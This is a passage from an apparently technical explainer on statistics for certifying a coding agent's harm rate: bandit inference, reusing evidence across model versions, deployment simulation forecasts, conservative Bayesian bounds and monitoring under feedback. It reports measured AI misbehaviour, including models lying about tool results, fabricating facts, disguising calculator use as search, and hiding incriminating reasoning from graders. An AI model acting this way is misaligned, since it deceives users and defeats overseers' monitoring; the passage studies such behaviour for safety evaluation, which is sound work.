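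The weighted estimate is right on average, but its error need not follow a normal distribution. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a similar two-stage trial with a million observations. The estimate for an option was precise if the option did well in the first half, because the algorithm then sampled it heavily, and much noisier if it did badly. Mixing these two cases gives the error heavier tails than a normal distribution, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors can fall short of 95% coverage even in a very large sample.

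They make two changes. The first is to use a doubly robust score,

Γₜ = m̂ₜ + Bₜ(Yₜ − m̂ₜ)/πₜ,

where m̂ₜ is a prediction of B's outcome based on earlier tasks. This has the same form as the correction for an automated grader, and a bad prediction does not bias it as long as the probabilities are right. The second change is to give each score a further weight hₜ, so that the estimate becomes Σ hₜΓₜ/Σ hₜ. The variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1/πₜ. With hₜ proportional to √πₜ, every task contributes the same amount of variance whichever way the algorithm turned, and the estimate is approximately normal. The standard error is √(Σ hₜ²(Γₜ − estimate)²)/Σ hₜ.

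For version B, the weights are about 0.71 for early tasks and 0.32 for later ones. With m̂ₜ set to zero for simplicity, the estimate is 1.08 per 1,000 with a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.22 for the plain weighted estimate.

A constant prediction barely reduces the variance when harm is rare. At πₜ = 0.1, it nearly halves the variance for an outcome that occurs in half of tasks, but reduces it by only about 0.1% for one that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. To reduce the variance much for rare harms, the prediction has to distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones.

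Hadad and colleagues assume that the versions and the mix of tasks stay the same, that the developer fixes T in advance, and that πₜ falls no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1. In their simulations with three options, the resulting intervals had roughly the right coverage. Ordinary intervals around the plain average had coverage well below the intended level when the options were similar.

Weighting can also correct for a router that looks at the task. If database work goes mostly to version A, A's record describes a riskier mix than B's, and πₜ has to be the probability for that particular task. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, extend the method to this case. They weight each doubly robust score by 1/σ̂ₜ, where σ̂ₜ is an estimate of the score's standard deviation that uses only earlier tasks. The interval is

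Σ(Γₜ/σ̂ₜ)/Σ(1/σ̂ₜ) ± 1.96 × √T/Σ(1/σ̂ₜ).

The method allows the prediction model to be wrong, but at each step t, every version must have at least a constant times 1/√t chance of being chosen for every kind of task. In experiments on 57 public datasets, it was the only method tested whose intervals had correct coverage.

*Valid Post-Contextual Bandit Inference* (van den Akker, Werker and Zhou, 2026) shows that the standard tests for a difference between versions A and B can lose their guarantee when there is a third version, C, because C's results affect how much data A and B receive. The paper's method computes a score for the difference itself at each task and then stabilises its variance. It requires sampling probabilities to stay above a fixed positive level.

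### What a probability of 0.001 does

Suppose the algorithm in the example cuts version B's probability to 0.001 instead of 0.1. B then runs about 180 of the last 180,000 tasks. If B's true harm rate is 1 per 1,000, those tasks have an 84% chance of including no harm, which would make the weighted estimate 28/200,000, or 0.14 per 1,000. A single harm would count as 1,000 harms and raise the estimate to 5.14 per 1,000. The estimate is therefore always far from the true rate, although it is still approximately right on average.

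Most of the time there are no late harms, and the usual interval then runs from 0.07 to 0.21 per 1,000, so the developer would confidently declare B safe when its harm rate is exactly at the limit. The weights of Hadad and colleagues reduce this problem, giving estimates of 1.00 with no late harm and 2.59 with one. But they cannot replace the missing information, and a normal approximation makes no sense when the expected number of late harms is 0.18.

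The remedy is to set a minimum probability of choosing each version before the quarter begins. The minimums in the theorems are too low to estimate the rates of rare harms, as the table shows for a version that stays at the minimum for all 200,000 tasks.

| Minimum probability at task t | Tasks the version gets | Expected harms at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.7)/2 | About 60 | 0.06 |
| 1/(2√t) | About 450 | 0.4 |
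| 1.5% | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 20 |

The share of tasks in the first row shrinks at a rate that Hadad and colleagues allow, and the share in the second at a rate that Bibaut and colleagues allow. A constant 1.5% is just enough for the rule of three if the version causes no harm. A version with a true harm rate of 0.5 per 1,000 needs about 10%, since the half-rate bet takes about 19,500 tasks on average to certify it. Giving 10% of tasks to a version that looks worse may cause some avoidable harm, and the developer has to decide whether the evidence justifies that risk. If harm rates drift, the developer has to keep taking the risk to keep the estimates current. Sahu and Wells prove that estimating every option's current performance requires continued sampling of all of them, even if the same one is best throughout.

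Weighting is impossible with a deterministic rule such as UCB1, because all versions but one have zero probability of receiving a given task. Log traffic that monitors never sample has the same problem. So does the three-trial example, where X cannot get the third trial if X fails and Y succeeds. Dividing X's third-trial outcome by the probability that X gets the trial gives an average of 0.375 instead of 0.5, because a quarter of the cases contribute nothing. Giving the loser even a 10% chance of the third trial would remove this bias.

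### Working in batches

If the developer updates the algorithm only once a week, the probabilities stay fixed within each week, and each week's data on a version are an ordinary random sample. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) makes use of this. In week j, let Nⱼ be the number of tasks B runs and p̂ⱼ its observed harm rate. The quantity √Nⱼ(p̂ⱼ − p)/σ is approximately standard normal whatever happened in earlier weeks. Adding it up over J weeks and dividing by √J therefore gives another standard normal quantity. Solving for p gives the estimate

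Σ√Nⱼ p̂ⱼ/Σ√Nⱼ, with standard error σ√J/Σ√Nⱼ.

Treating the two stages of the example as two batches gives an estimated harm rate of 1.17 per 1,000 for version B, with a standard error of 0.20. This is close to the other estimates, and the developer can calculate it without the probabilities. The method can also give each week its own harm rate, which is useful when the work changes from week to week.

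Each batch has to be large enough for a normal approximation. If B gets 1% of a week's 15,000 tasks, it runs 150 of them. With a harm rate exactly at the limit, it would cause 0.15 harms on average, which is too few for the approximation to work. The developer needs longer batches or a higher minimum probability.

An even simpler approach is to keep part of the traffic away from the algorithm. Nie and colleagues compare their bias correction with such held-out data. If a coin toss assigns 10% of the quarter's tasks, each version gets about 10,000 tasks that the algorithm never influenced, and an ordinary fixed-sample test applies to them. A version passes at the 5% level if it causes at most four harms in those tasks. But the test ignores the other 90% of the data.

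### Bounds that hold while the algorithm runs

All the intervals so far are valid only for a single check at the end. The fixed bets from earlier sections allow continuous checking and need no weights or assignment probabilities. To bound version A's harm rate, the gambler bets only on the tasks that A runs. The same proof still holds, even for UCB1, because the algorithm decides who gets a task before its outcome is known. Hadad and colleagues likewise note that confidence sequences for an option's plain average are valid without restrictions on how the algorithm assigns trials.

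In the example, version A ends the quarter with 128 harms in 172,000 tasks. The two fixed bets give an upper bound of 0.94 harms per 1,000 tasks for A and 1.80 for B. If the developer plans to certify whichever version passes, each bound should use half of the 5% error level. This raises A's bound to 0.96, which still passes. The plain average is biased here too, but these bounds are wide enough to cover it.

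Each bound covers the tasks that the version actually ran. If the router sends the easy tasks to A, the bound says little about A's harm rate on all tasks. That question calls for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one rule to estimate how another rule would have done. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructed such intervals from betting games. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extend them to assignment rules that learn as they go and to outcomes that change over time. Each outcome gets the weight

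(probability of the chosen version under the rule of interest)/(probability under the rule in use).

For the rule "send everything to A", this is 1/πₜ for A's tasks and 0 for the others.

The confidence sequences depend on the observed variance of the weighted outcomes, so the developer doesn't need to know the largest possible weight. This matters when a few cases have extreme weights. In one example, most patients have a 1 in 5 chance of getting a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Most weights are therefore 5, and an interval based on the maximum of 1,000 would be much too wide.

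If the weights have no known limit, an upper bound on harm must come from a lower bound on the share of harmless tasks, because a single unseen harm could carry any weight. Plain weighting makes that lower bound loose. With a constant selection probability of 0.1, a true harm rate of 1 per 1,000 and 200,000 tasks, the weighted harmless share has a standard error of 6.7 per 1,000, far larger than the limit on the harm rate. A doubly robust score that predicts each task is harmless with probability 0.999 reduces the standard error to about 0.22 per 1,000. The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues allows such scores, and a developer who wants to bound rare harms should use them.

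The method requires that every version the rule of interest might use had a known, positive probability of being chosen, so it can't be used with UCB1. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the current Bayesian probability that it is the best, qualifies if the developer can compute those probabilities. Tasks and outcomes may drift, but they must not depend on which versions ran earlier. If customers become careless because version A has served them well, the interval still covers a well-defined average, but it no longer shows what would have happened if A had handled every task from the start.

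### Rerunning the algorithm in simulation

The developer knows the algorithm's code, so another way to learn how it distorts the averages is to run it many times on simulated outcomes. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, use this to build an interval for one option:

1. Pick a candidate value for the option's true average.
2. Estimate the other options' averages from the data and raise them slightly.
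3. Simulate the whole experiment many times with these values, using the same algorithm.
4. Keep the candidate if the average observed in the real experiment falls within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.
5. Repeat for other candidates. The values kept form the interval.

The second step is called simulation with optimism. Without it, the method can fail when options are nearly tied. Suppose the algorithm splits the first half of the trials evenly and gives the rest to the leader. In a near tie, the leader depends on a difference about as small as the error in estimating the rival's average. A simulation that uses the raw estimate therefore misestimates each option's chance of leading, and more data don't help because the difference and the error shrink together.

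This approach works for UCB and other deterministic rules, and its intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and the theory in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers only two kinds of algorithm, UCB and explore-then-commit, the rule in the example above. For a coding agent, the simulation should draw yes-or-no outcomes at realistic harm rates, because normally distributed noise would misrepresent a record with few harms.

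Praharaj and colleagues instead estimate the average result of the whole adaptive system if someone deployed it again. Results vary between runs because the algorithm may find the safer version early or spend weeks on the wrong one. They fit a model of each option's outcomes, simulate the algorithm in that model, and widen the interval to allow for errors in the fitted model. Their method doesn't require stability or weights, but the original data must include enough trials of every option. A developer could use it to predict the harm rate of the whole routing system over another quarter if the tasks and versions stay the same.

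### Choosing a method

The fixed bets are the best default for the coding agent. They require the fewest assumptions, work when harms are few and let the developer stop at any time. The other methods are useful for questions the bets can't address, or when a narrower interval justifies stronger assumptions.

| Situation | Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate on the tasks each version ran, with repeated looks | Fixed bets on those tasks | Assignment before the outcome | Says nothing about tasks the version did not get |
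| One look, and the developer can spare some traffic | Random slice kept away from the algorithm | A sample size fixed in advance | Slice too small for the limit |
| One look, random assignment with known probabilities | Stabilised weights, from Hadad and colleagues | Constant harm rates, a minimum probability | Few harms, or probabilities near 0.001 |
| The same, but the router looks at the task | Weights of 1/σ̂ₜ, from Bibaut and colleagues | Every version possible on every kind of task | As above, and when the mix of tasks drifts |
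| Comparing two versions among three or more | Weighted difference score, from van den Akker and colleagues | Probabilities above a fixed level | A version the algorithm has dropped |
| Weekly updates | *Inference for Batched Bandits* | Large batches, a minimum probability | Batches with hardly any harms |
| How one version would have done on all tasks, with repeated looks | Off-policy sequences, from Waudby-Smith and colleagues | Known positive probabilities, doubly robust scores for rare harms | Deterministic rules, or users who react to earlier versions |
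| UCB data already collected, one look | Ordinary interval, following Khamaru and Zhang | A stable algorithm and a large sample | One-sided tests of tied versions, wrong models |
| UCB or explore-then-commit data, one look | Simulation with optimism, from Cho and colleagues | The algorithm's exact code, a large sample | Unrealistic simulated outcomes |
| Expected harm rate of the whole routing system | Simulation, from Praharaj and colleagues | A good model of outcomes, enough trials of every version | Tasks or versions that change |

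## Carrying evidence from one model version to the next

At the end of the quarter, the coding agent's developer has a valid bound on version A's harm rate and replaces version A with version B. The developer could assume that the harm rate will stay the same, or ignore A's record and start again. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, is close to the second option. It accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They object that the old record is still relevant because small changes rarely ruin reliability, but concede that it is hard to quantify how much less relevant it has become.

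### Why reweighting old outputs fails

In principle, the developer could apply the off-policy weights from the previous section to all of version A's outputs. Each output's weight would be its probability under version B divided by its probability under A.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is the product of the per-token ratios. If B gives each token in a 500-token harmful output 1.02 times the probability that A gave it, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, so that one output counts as about 20,000 harms. If the ratio is 0.98 per token, the weight is about 0.00004, and the output counts as almost no harm.

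The weights average 1, so a few very large ones must offset many near zero. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 200,000 weighted tasks with 500-token outputs provide only as much information as about 1,350 unweighted ones. With 2,000-token outputs, they provide less information than a single unweighted task, and a coding agent's transcripts are often longer than that. Weighting also cannot detect a failure that never appeared in A's outputs, because there is no output to weight.

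### Regenerating the next reply

In June 2026, OpenAI published an alternative called deployment simulation, in which the new model writes new replies to old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This is the opening.
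2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The replies come from the new model, so they need no weights. Only the openings are old.

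The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier came from deployments of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, 11 were disallowed content and the rest were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulator and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, although not all of them preceded the deployment. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

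### How the forecasts did

One baseline was OpenAI's existing test set of challenging prompts, which are real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

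Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the prompts in two. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model scored zero on the prompts, so they predicted no change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which changes will be large, so 20 out of 27 is the more useful figure.

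The other baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no support for the claim that the simulation forecasts better overall (p = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the 9 with small changes. The p-value had been 0.20 before the team found that a transcription error in one of GPT-5.2's rates had favoured the simulation.

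These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have given an estimate only about 3 times too low. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were below the real rate, and underestimates are the dangerous errors for a safety claim. With an error of 21 times, the coding agent's real harm rate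 could be above the limit even if the forecast were 0.05 per 1,000.

### Old openings and an imperfect environment

The openings contain the old model's replies, and users wrote their messages in response to those replies. A more capable model will get different requests. The simulated environment may also differ from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two errors after the release by having GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own traffic as well:

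- The simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own openings should equal its real rate, so any gap is due to the environment.
- The gap between its simulated rates on its own openings and on GPT-5.2's is due to the openings.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used in the product, and has since fixed it. The coding agent's developer can do part of this check before release by rerunning version A on A's own openings and comparing the result with A's logged harm rate.

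Simulating a coding agent is harder because its next step depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model shown one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids and 50% expected by chance. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it could still get the rate of rare deletions wrong. OpenAI also compared misbehaviour rates directly, and GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates were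 just about within each other's error bars.

OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be because they missed more of Astra's misaligned behaviour.

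### Whether models notice, and whether outsiders can do it

A forecast would be useless if models behaved well only because they recognised a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether complete conversations were tests or real use. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of cases from conventional evaluations. However, GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the simulated conversations itself, so the result doesn't show whether a new model would notice that a different model had written them.

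Outside auditors have no access to recent private conversations, but they can use the public WildChat collection. For the three newest models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat openings and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. When two models were compared, WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave more often in 64% of cases. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often with WildChat openings as in real use, although much older models had written the earlier replies. Auditors usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. These averages understate the error to expect for a coding agent, because errors were much larger in the categories closest to agentic work.

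### From a forecasting record to a guarantee

Deployment simulation has a measured forecasting record, but that record does not guarantee coverage. The openings are a random sample, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid for the rate in the simulation. There is no guarantee, at any error level, on how far that rate is from the rate after release.

The study attaches an error level to one claim, that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times, on average, in the 700,000 real conversations the team audited, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%, which is the claim's error level. The claim assumes that there are no more than ten new kinds and that the audit finds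 any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for the second assumption comes from a single, fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

If past forecast errors were exchangeable with the next one, they could turn the forecasts into guaranteed bounds. The next error would then exceed the largest of n past errors with probability at most 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% for the 20 errors from GPT-5.4. The worst underestimate among them was by a factor of 21, so multiplying a new forecast by 21 would give a 95% upper bound. But all 20 errors come from one release and one simulator, and few of the behaviours have much in common with deleting a database. A better series would contain one error per release for the same harm, with the same simulator and graders. The developer would need 19 such errors for a 95% bound, which would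 take more than three years at the pace of the four releases in the study. Every improvement to the simulator would also make the earlier errors less comparable with later ones.

### Counting safe operation with a worst-case prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from reliability engineering, combines a record of safe operation with earlier evidence without requiring the assessor to justify a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only one or two prior beliefs, and the method uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable result.

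Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a single main belief: with confidence θ, the harm rate is at or below a goal ε that is stricter than the limit p0. If n tasks pass without harm, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p0. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

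θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)ⁿ].

The table applies this to the agent's limit of 1 in 1,000, with a goal of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Tasks without harm for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The rule of three needs 2,995 tasks and no prior belief. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. Showing that these cars kill no more often than human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that they are a hundred times safer, and 476 million if only 10% confident. Kalra and Paddock, who used no prior belief, calculated 275 million.

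The 95% here is a degree of belief, not an error level. An agent exactly at the limit would get through 830 tasks without harm 44% of the time. Accepting that test is reasonable only if the 90% prior confidence is justified, for instance because simple permission controls have been checked thoroughly and nine in ten comparable systems met their goal. Slides by Strigini (2025) show that a small doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. If an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is 1 in 10 million, but thinks it could otherwise be 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000.

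One harmful event raises the number of tasks required much more here than in an ordinary test. Under the worst prior after such an event, an agent that meets its goal is almost harmless, so a harm is strong evidence that this agent doesn't meet it. If the developer can justify a lower limit of 1 in a million on the harm rate, one event raises the requirement from 830 tasks to about 7,660. Without such a limit, no number of tasks is enough. This method would therefore not support Version A, which had 160 harms in 200,000 tasks, even though the fixed bets certify it.

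The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make the conclusions extremely optimistic, because software whose failure rate is too high may still be very likely to complete a long test without failing. For example, 830 tasks from one customer's routine jobs are much weaker evidence than 830 varied tasks.

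*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the approach to plan a gradual release, in which safe operation at each stage supports a larger next stage. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that new permission controls have made one kind of harm impossible. After any number of tasks without that harm, the chance of completing the same number again without it is at least 97%. In Littlewood and Strigini's argument, that chance was only 50% for an observer with no prior opinion. But a single harm of that kind disproves the developer's belief, and the calculation applies only until the agent or its controls are updated.

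### How an update can void the old record

To carry version A's record over to B, the developer has to add a belief about the change: with confidence φ, B's harm rate is no higher than A's. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when φ is greater than 1 − θ, the worst prior then divides its probability among three cases:

- Both versions meet the goal exactly, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both are at the limit, with probability 1 − θ.
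- A is almost harmless and B is at the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

If φ is 1, the last case disappears and A's tasks count as if B had run them. Any φ below 1 changes this considerably. The table gives the number of tasks B must complete without harm for 95% confidence, with θ at 90% and the same goal and limit as before.

| Tasks without harm on A | B's tasks if φ is 99% | B's tasks if φ is 90% |
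|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 1,730 |
| 830 | 240 | 1,450 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1,520 |
| 200,000 | 20,500 | 23,200 |

With 99% confidence that B is no worse than A, 5,000 tasks on A are enough to accept B untested. With 90% confidence, A's record hardly helps. In the last row, counterintuitively, a quarter without harm on A makes B harder to accept than if A had never run. Zhao and colleagues call such a record "too good to be true". If A completes 200,000 tasks without harm, its rate of harm is probably far below the goal of 1 in 10,000. Of the three cases, only the one in which B is unsafe allows A's rate to be that low, so nearly all the probability moves to that case.

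A real assessor would take this result as a reason to state more beliefs, such as separate confidence that B meets the goal. Salako and colleagues tried several such additions. Some reduced the testing that B needs, but under all of them the requirement eventually grew without limit as A's record lengthened. None of the added beliefs ruled out B being very unreliable when A is very reliable.

The result therefore depends heavily on φ, which Salako and colleagues would base on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. Removing a known defect or adding an independent safety monitor can justify a high value, but retraining a language model is a different kind of change. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the measured rate rose in 13 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. Some of the rises were tiny, and changes in what users asked for may explain others, but this record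 does not support a φ of 90%. If the developer set φ at 35%, the share of categories in which the rate did not rise, then after 830 harmless tasks on A, version B would need about 4,500 of its own, more than the 2,995 needed without any prior belief.

A newer version of the method counts the old record but limits its influence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios. They assume 80% confidence that the car meets a goal of 1 in 10,000 in each season and 90% confidence that it does no worse in summer than in winter. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace about 120 summer ones. The car stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work.

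### Using old evidence to place the bets

The developer can start a new betting test on B's own tasks and use a forecast or a predecessor's record only to set the size of the bets. This keeps the 5% error level, because the developer fixes the bets before B's first outcome and the proof from the certification test therefore still applies.

Suppose the simulation forecasts a harm rate of 0.1 per 1,000 for B. If the forecast is right, a bet on that rate certifies B after about 4,500 tasks on average, compared with 6,950 for the half-rate bet. Even if the real rate is 21 times the forecast, which puts B over the limit, B has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. A stake placed on 0.1 shrinks in the long run once the true rate exceeds about 0.39 per 1,000, so the developer should again put part of the stake on a higher rate such as 0.8.

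## Monitoring a system that changes its own data

Once version B is in service, the developer needs a monitor that detects a rise in B's harm rate. But acting on the monitor's warnings changes the data that would show whether they were right.

Suppose the monitor flags 4,000 of the coding agent's tasks in a quarter, and 60 of them would destroy something if they ran. An engineer reviews each flagged task before it runs and stops 50 of the 60. The log then shows only 10 flagged tasks that destroyed something, so the flags seem to be right 0.25% of the time instead of 1.5%. A manager who reads the log might decide the alerts waste time and switch them off, and tasks like the 50 the engineer stopped would then run.

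### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcomes it is about. Perdomo and colleagues formalised it in 2020, and Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, build on their definitions. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when someone deploys that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a case z. The performative risk is

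PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its errors and the cases it receives. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Retraining would leave a performatively stable model unchanged, because it already has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces.

Suppose a model predicts the harm rate of database tasks, and engineers check more carefully when the prediction is high. Without any warning, the rate is 10 per 1,000, and each extra 1 per 1,000 in the prediction lowers the actual rate by 0.5. A prediction of 10 therefore reduces the rate to 5. The developer retrains the model, which now predicts 5, so the engineers check less carefully and the rate rises to 7.5. Further retraining gives rates of 6.25, then 6.9, and eventually 6.67, the stable point where the prediction matches the actual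 rate. However, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 20, which makes the engineers careful enough to prevent every harm. The prediction is then far above the actual rate of 0, but its average squared error is only 0.0004, compared with 0.0066 at the stable point, because outcomes that are always harmless are easier to predict.

Retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth, has a single well-defined minimum, and the data respond weakly enough to the model. A confidence interval for a retrained model must also allow for errors from earlier rounds, since each estimate helped to produce the next round's data. Li and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for this process. With one parameter and equally large rounds, the variance of the estimate, multiplied by the sample size, follows

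Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + s²,

where s² is the sampling variance of the current round and g measures how far a small change in one round's model moves the next. An ordinary interval omits g²Vₜ. In the database example g is −0.5, so the variance settles at 1.33s² and an ordinary 95% interval covers its target only about 91% of the time.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory and tests it on a simulated lending market, where high interest rates drive away the safest borrowers. Under strong feedback, ordinary intervals after 20 rounds covered their target 88.8% of the time, and corrected ones 94.7%. An interval from a single round of fitting covered its own target 95% of the time but the stable point only 4.43% of the time. In another experiment, a router learned whether to send questions to a language model's fast or slow mode, using whichever mode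 had produced the best answer so far. Single-round intervals covered that system's stable point 85% of the time, and the omitted variance hardly mattered because the feedback was weak.

A developer who doesn't know how the data respond to the model has to estimate g by deploying slightly altered versions and comparing the data they produce. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also covers several models that influence one another's data. The conditions on the loss rule out applying these results to a whole language model, but the coding agent's developer could use them for a small component, such as a router or a risk score. A claim also needs to specify whether it describes the system before or after its users have reacted, because an interval that is right before they react can be almost always wrong afterwards, as the 4.43% figure shows.

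### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. When doctors see a warning, they order antibiotics sooner. If the antibiotics prevent shock, the correct warning counts as a false alarm.

An analyst could look only at patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. But these are mostly patients with low predicted risk, so their overall error rate is misleading, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the system more or less. Feng and colleagues show that an analyst can still detect a change by comparing patients with the same predicted risk, if either of two assumptions holds:

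- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded details, the decision to treat carries no information about what would have happened without treatment.
- Time-constant selection bias: doctors may act on something nobody recorded, but at each level of predicted risk, the resulting gap between untreated patients and all patients stays the same over time.

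If selection bias is constant over time, it cancels when the analyst compares two periods, but it still distorts any estimate of the risk itself. Assuming constant bias can therefore support an alarm that the agent has got worse, but not a claim that its harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. In both cases, the analyst must also keep the data for monitoring separate from the data for updating the model. If doctors treat every high-risk patient, there are no untreated high-risk patients whose outcomes could show that the model has deteriorated.

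Randomising the response to a model's predictions removes the need to know why people acted. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can arrange follow-up appointments. If the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities, inverse probability weighting recovers the model's accuracy. Without randomisation, the analyst needs conditional exchangeability, some chance of either decision for every kind of patient, and a preliminary period to learn how doctors decide. The requirement that either decision be possible is harder to meet when the model is accurate, because doctors follow it more closely.

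In the study's simulations, randomisation sped up detection when the deterioration affected patients with appointments, because appointments were less common and randomising produced more of them. It slowed detection when the deterioration affected patients without appointments. A third kind of check, which looks for overconfident risk predictions in any subgroup, was consistently the most powerful of the valid methods and worked about equally well with and without randomisation. Without randomisation, it still needs conditional exchangeability. Ignoring the problem gave erratic results, sometimes the fastest detection and sometimes among the slowest.

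The coding agent's developer can't let destructive commands run on customers' servers as an experiment, but can run the stopped commands on a copy of the server. A random 5% of the 4,000 flagged tasks would include about 3 of the 60 harmful ones, and the weighted estimate would have a standard deviation of about 34. Running all 4,000 removes this sampling error, as long as the copy behaves like the real server. The developer needs these runs to judge the monitor or to decide whether to remove the engineers. A claim about the agent with its engineers in place can use the 10 harms among the flagged tasks, which is the correct count for that setup.

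### What an alarm means

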